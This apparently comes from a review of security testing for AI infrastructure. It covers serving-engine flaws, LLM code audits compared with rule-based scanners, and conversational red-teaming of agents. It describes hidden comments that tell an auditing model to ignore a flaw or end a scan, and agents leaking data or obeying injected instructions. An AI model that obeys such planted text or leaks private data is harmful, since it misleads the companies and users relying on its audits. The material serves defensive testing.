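| Crashes or hangs | 2 | 1 |
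| Total | 13 | 10 |

All ten confirmed flaws are in the table, so the missing two must be unconfirmed.

One confirmed flaw, CVE-2026-7141, lets a request corrupt the cached results used to generate another user's answer. In one test, the model correctly answered 87 to an arithmetic question when the question ran alone. When it ran alongside the triggering request, the model answered 63 in all ten trials, in fluent prose and without an error message. The researchers got the same wrong answers after replacing the triggering request's text, so an attacker could spoil other users' answers but apparently couldn't choose what those answers said.

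One client slowed a vLLM server for every user by repeatedly sending a valid but demanding request, never more than one at a time. Eight other clients normally waited a median of 12.1 milliseconds for the first token of a reply. In the 47 minutes after the demanding requests began, only 16 of those clients' requests received a first token, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a 1,361-fold increase, but the two medians give about 1,550, so their figure presumably comes from another measure, such as the average. Either number understates the harm, because nearly all of the eight clients' requests got no reply. The demanding requests slowed the central loop that handles everyone's work, and service recovered when the requests stopped.

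A scanner can't recognise these flaws from a single reply, because each request is valid and the server seems normal. To actively test for the slowdown, a scanner would have to cause it, as with memory exhaustion.

Once the maintainers publish an advisory, however, an ordinary version rule can detect either flaw. The rule checks the version number, so it doesn't have to describe the timing of the requests. GRIEF's results alone don't show which versions are affected, because the researchers tested only vLLM 0.18.0 and 0.19.0 and SGLang 0.5.10.post1. Some of these flaws also depend on an option, as the llama.cpp flaw does on the RPC server. For example, one SGLang crash that GRIEF found occurs only on servers using LoRA adapters.

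### Does each layer need its own kind of evidence?

Yang and colleagues argue that no single method can cover a whole AI system. Their argument has four premises:

1. Different kinds of flaw need different evidence to show that they exist.
2. A test is valid only if it can produce the evidence that the flaw needs.
3. Each layer of an AI system has its own kind of flaw and so needs its own kind of evidence.
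4. Each testing method produces one kind of evidence.

It follows that a scanner with only one method will miss flaws in the other layers. They match the layers, evidence and methods as follows:

| Layer | Kind of evidence | Example | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as serving engines | Signature | A version in an affected range | Rule matching |
| MCP servers and skills | Semantic | A tool whose code does something its description hides | Audit by a language model |
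| A running agent | Behavioural | An agent that reveals its private instructions when asked | Conversation with the agent |
| The model itself | Statistical | The share of many attack prompts that succeed | Large-scale testing |

They recommend using the cheapest method that can produce the necessary evidence.

The first two premises are sound. Version checks cannot show whether an agent reveals its instructions. But the third premise is wrong for serving engines, which Yang and colleagues place under signatures. Oligo Security found the ShadowMQ flaws by reading code, which is semantic evidence. GRIEF had to run the engines to find its flaws, which is behavioural evidence. The case for the slowdown relies on thousands of measured response times, which are closer to statistical evidence.

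The premise is defensible if the infrastructure layer covers only known flaws, which is how Yang and colleagues describe it. They acknowledge that rules are weaker where no advisory exists, and say that semantic analysis in later layers fills the gap. But those layers examine MCP servers, skills and agents, not the code of vLLM or SGLang. A company that followed the scheme literally would have no method for finding an unpublished flaw in its serving engine.

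The fourth premise is also too strict. A language model with suitable tools can check a version, read code, send requests to a running program and repeat the test many times, so it can produce all four kinds of evidence. Yang and colleagues accept that a stronger method can do a weaker one's job, but they argue against a universal scanner partly because the stronger method is slower, more expensive and less reproducible.

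Their conclusion still holds for rule matching, which can't produce the other three kinds of evidence. Choosing a method by flaw instead of by layer would be more useful, since a single serving engine can need all four.

### How language models audit code

AI-Infra-Guard audits an MCP server's source code in three stages. A language model first surveys the project, then reads the code for flaws, and finally reviews its findings to remove errors. At each step it decides which file to read or what to search for next. Its instructions describe ten kinds of flaw in ordinary language and when not to report them.

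This lets the model take a program's purpose into account. A related audit checks agent skills. Reading a password file may be normal for a skill that manages settings but suspicious for one that formats text, and a text pattern would give the same result for both.

**False reports.** Yang and colleagues say that these audits fail mainly by reporting too much. With the nine models they tested, the skill audit wrongly flagged between 1.2% and 18.7% of harmless skills. At least 92% of each model's reports were correct, but the published rates imply that about 70% of the skills in the test were risky. If only 1% of the skills in a real marketplace were risky, about 45% of the reports would be correct with the model that had the fewest false positives, and only 5% with the model that had the most.

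Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, tested audits on a real AI gateway whose flaws were not public, so the models could not have memorised the advisories. They ran 24 combinations of a model and an auditing tool twice each on about 150 files, and confirmed 265 distinct security flaws:

- **Coverage.** The best combination found 160 of the 265 (60%) over its two runs. Only one combination found each of another 38 or so flaws that the rest missed, so using several models helps.
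- **False reports.** Between 5.5% and 34.5% of the reports were wrong or impossible to confirm, even after each model had checked its own work.
- **Cost.** Each confirmed flaw cost between 1 cent and $2.90, excluding the later independent review.
- **Repeatability.** An average run found 68% to 91% of what the same combination found over two runs.

Gemma-4-31B had the lowest cost per flaw, about a cent, but it was not the best value because it found only 21 flaws per run. GLM-5.3-Flash found 93.5 per run at 5 cents each. When the models checked their own findings, they kept 3,979 correct ones across all the runs but discarded another 455, about 10% of all correct findings.

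The figure of 265 may overstate the danger. The researchers confirmed findings with a second model and working demonstrations, but a gateway's maintainers might accept some of the risks or block them with protections outside the code. The models also tended to exaggerate severity. Rules still helped find flaws that no rule described, because the tool used simple text patterns to choose which files the models would read.

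The code under audit can contain hidden instructions for the model, such as instructions in a comment to ignore a flaw or end the scan. AI-Infra-Guard tells the model to treat everything it reads as data. It also stops the model from opening files outside the project and prevents text in the files it reads from adding tasks or ending the audit. These limits reduce the damage, but the model has to read comments to understand the code, and a misleading comment could still cause it to judge a real flaw harmless.

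This kind of persuasion doesn't work on rule-based code scanners, so they provide a useful second check. But some, including Semgrep and Bandit, let a comment in the code switch off a rule. Anyone scanning a stranger's code should disable that feature.

### Language models and rule-based tools on the same code

Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, compared five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models with Snyk Code, a rule-based scanner. Each scanned the same ten small JavaScript programs five times. These are the results for Snyk Code and three of the Claude configurations:

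| | Snyk Code | Opus 4.6 Medium | Opus 4.7 Max | Sonnet 4.6 High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk's findings that it also found | 100% | 68.0% | 71.4% | 81.3% |
| Its reports that matched Snyk's | 100% | 91.5% | 69.6% | 58.6% |
| Average time per scan | 14.8 s | 27.3 s | 37.4 s | 94.8 s |
| Model cost per scan | None | $0.06 | $0.36 | $0.13 |
| Extra reports that appeared in only one of five runs | None | 0 of 5 | 17 of 36 | 25 of 54 |

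Snyk makes Snyk Code, and the study used the scanner's own findings as the answer key. Snyk Code therefore gets perfect scores automatically, and the first two rows measure agreement with it, not accuracy. In one program, every Claude run reported an SQL injection in a function that printed the query without running it, which Snyk Code correctly did not flag. In another, every Claude run found what looks like a real SQL injection that Snyk Code had missed.

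The results on repeatability are more reliable because they don't depend on the answer key. Snyk Code gave the same results every time. A Claude configuration shared 158 findings with Snyk Code, and 134 of them appeared in all five runs. Of its 161 other findings, 80 appeared in only one run.

Repeating an audit turns up more possible flaws, but each repeat tends to add fewer. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical scans of Pillow, a Python imaging library, by a language-model agent. Each scan reported between 125 and 147 locations. Together they reported 243 distinct locations, but only 56 appeared in all ten scans. On average, three scans found about 76% of the combined total and five about 86%. These are reported locations, not confirmed flaws, so extra scans can also add false alarms.

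Other comparisons differ on which approach is more accurate. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), the free edition of Semgrep found none of the known flaws in four WordPress plugins, while language models found three of the four. In *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026), Bandit was faster and more accurate than agents using open-source models, which had false-positive rates of 49% to 90%. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that both approaches produced mostly false alarms on whole projects. The language-model tools took hours to days and could cost over $1,000.

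The choice of rules explains some of the disagreement. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, raised CodeQL's recall on OpenClaw advisories from 13.8% to 75.1% by writing rules based on earlier advisories, although the new rules needed a lot of manual checking. The choice of model matters too. Anthropic reports that the share of flaws models find on CyberGym, an academic benchmark, rose from under 20% in early 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Comparisons that used older models may therefore underestimate current ones.

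Rules are fast and consistent, so a development team can use them to check every change. Language-model audits are better suited to occasional deeper reviews, with several runs and someone to check the results. The reviewer can sensibly start with findings that recur across runs, but a finding that appears only once can still be real.

### Testing a running agent

Suppose a company's invoice assistant should show employees only their own department's invoices. Another company may run the same version of the same agent platform with different instructions, tools and permissions. The first company's assistant might reveal other departments' invoices while the second company's refuses. A rule that checks the platform's version cannot tell the two assistants apart, and no advisory will cover the first company's flaw, because the mistake is in that company's own setup.

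AI-Infra-Guard tests such agents by talking to them. It first uses a model to find out what the agent can do. Four testers then look for leaked data, misuse of tools, obedience to instructions hidden in documents, and actions the user has no right to request. Each tester reads the agent's reply before choosing its next message, and can try stronger approaches if the first ones fail. Limits on the number of attempts control the cost, since each message to a hosted agent may cost money.

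The evidence has to come from the agent's response, because the tester wrote the attack. For example, the tester can put a harmless marker, called a canary, in information the agent should keep private. If the marker appears in a reply, the agent has leaked it. A simple text rule can detect the marker, but it can't identify which conversation will make the agent reveal it.

Finding no leak in a test is weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose an agent reveals private data in 5% of test conversations. Ten independent conversations would show no leak about 60% of the time (0.95^10), and 60 conversations would show none about 5% of the time. The company also needs to repeat the tests whenever it changes the agent's model, instructions or tools. Testing a copy of the agent with invented data is safest, because a successful test on the live agent could expose real invoices or send real messages.
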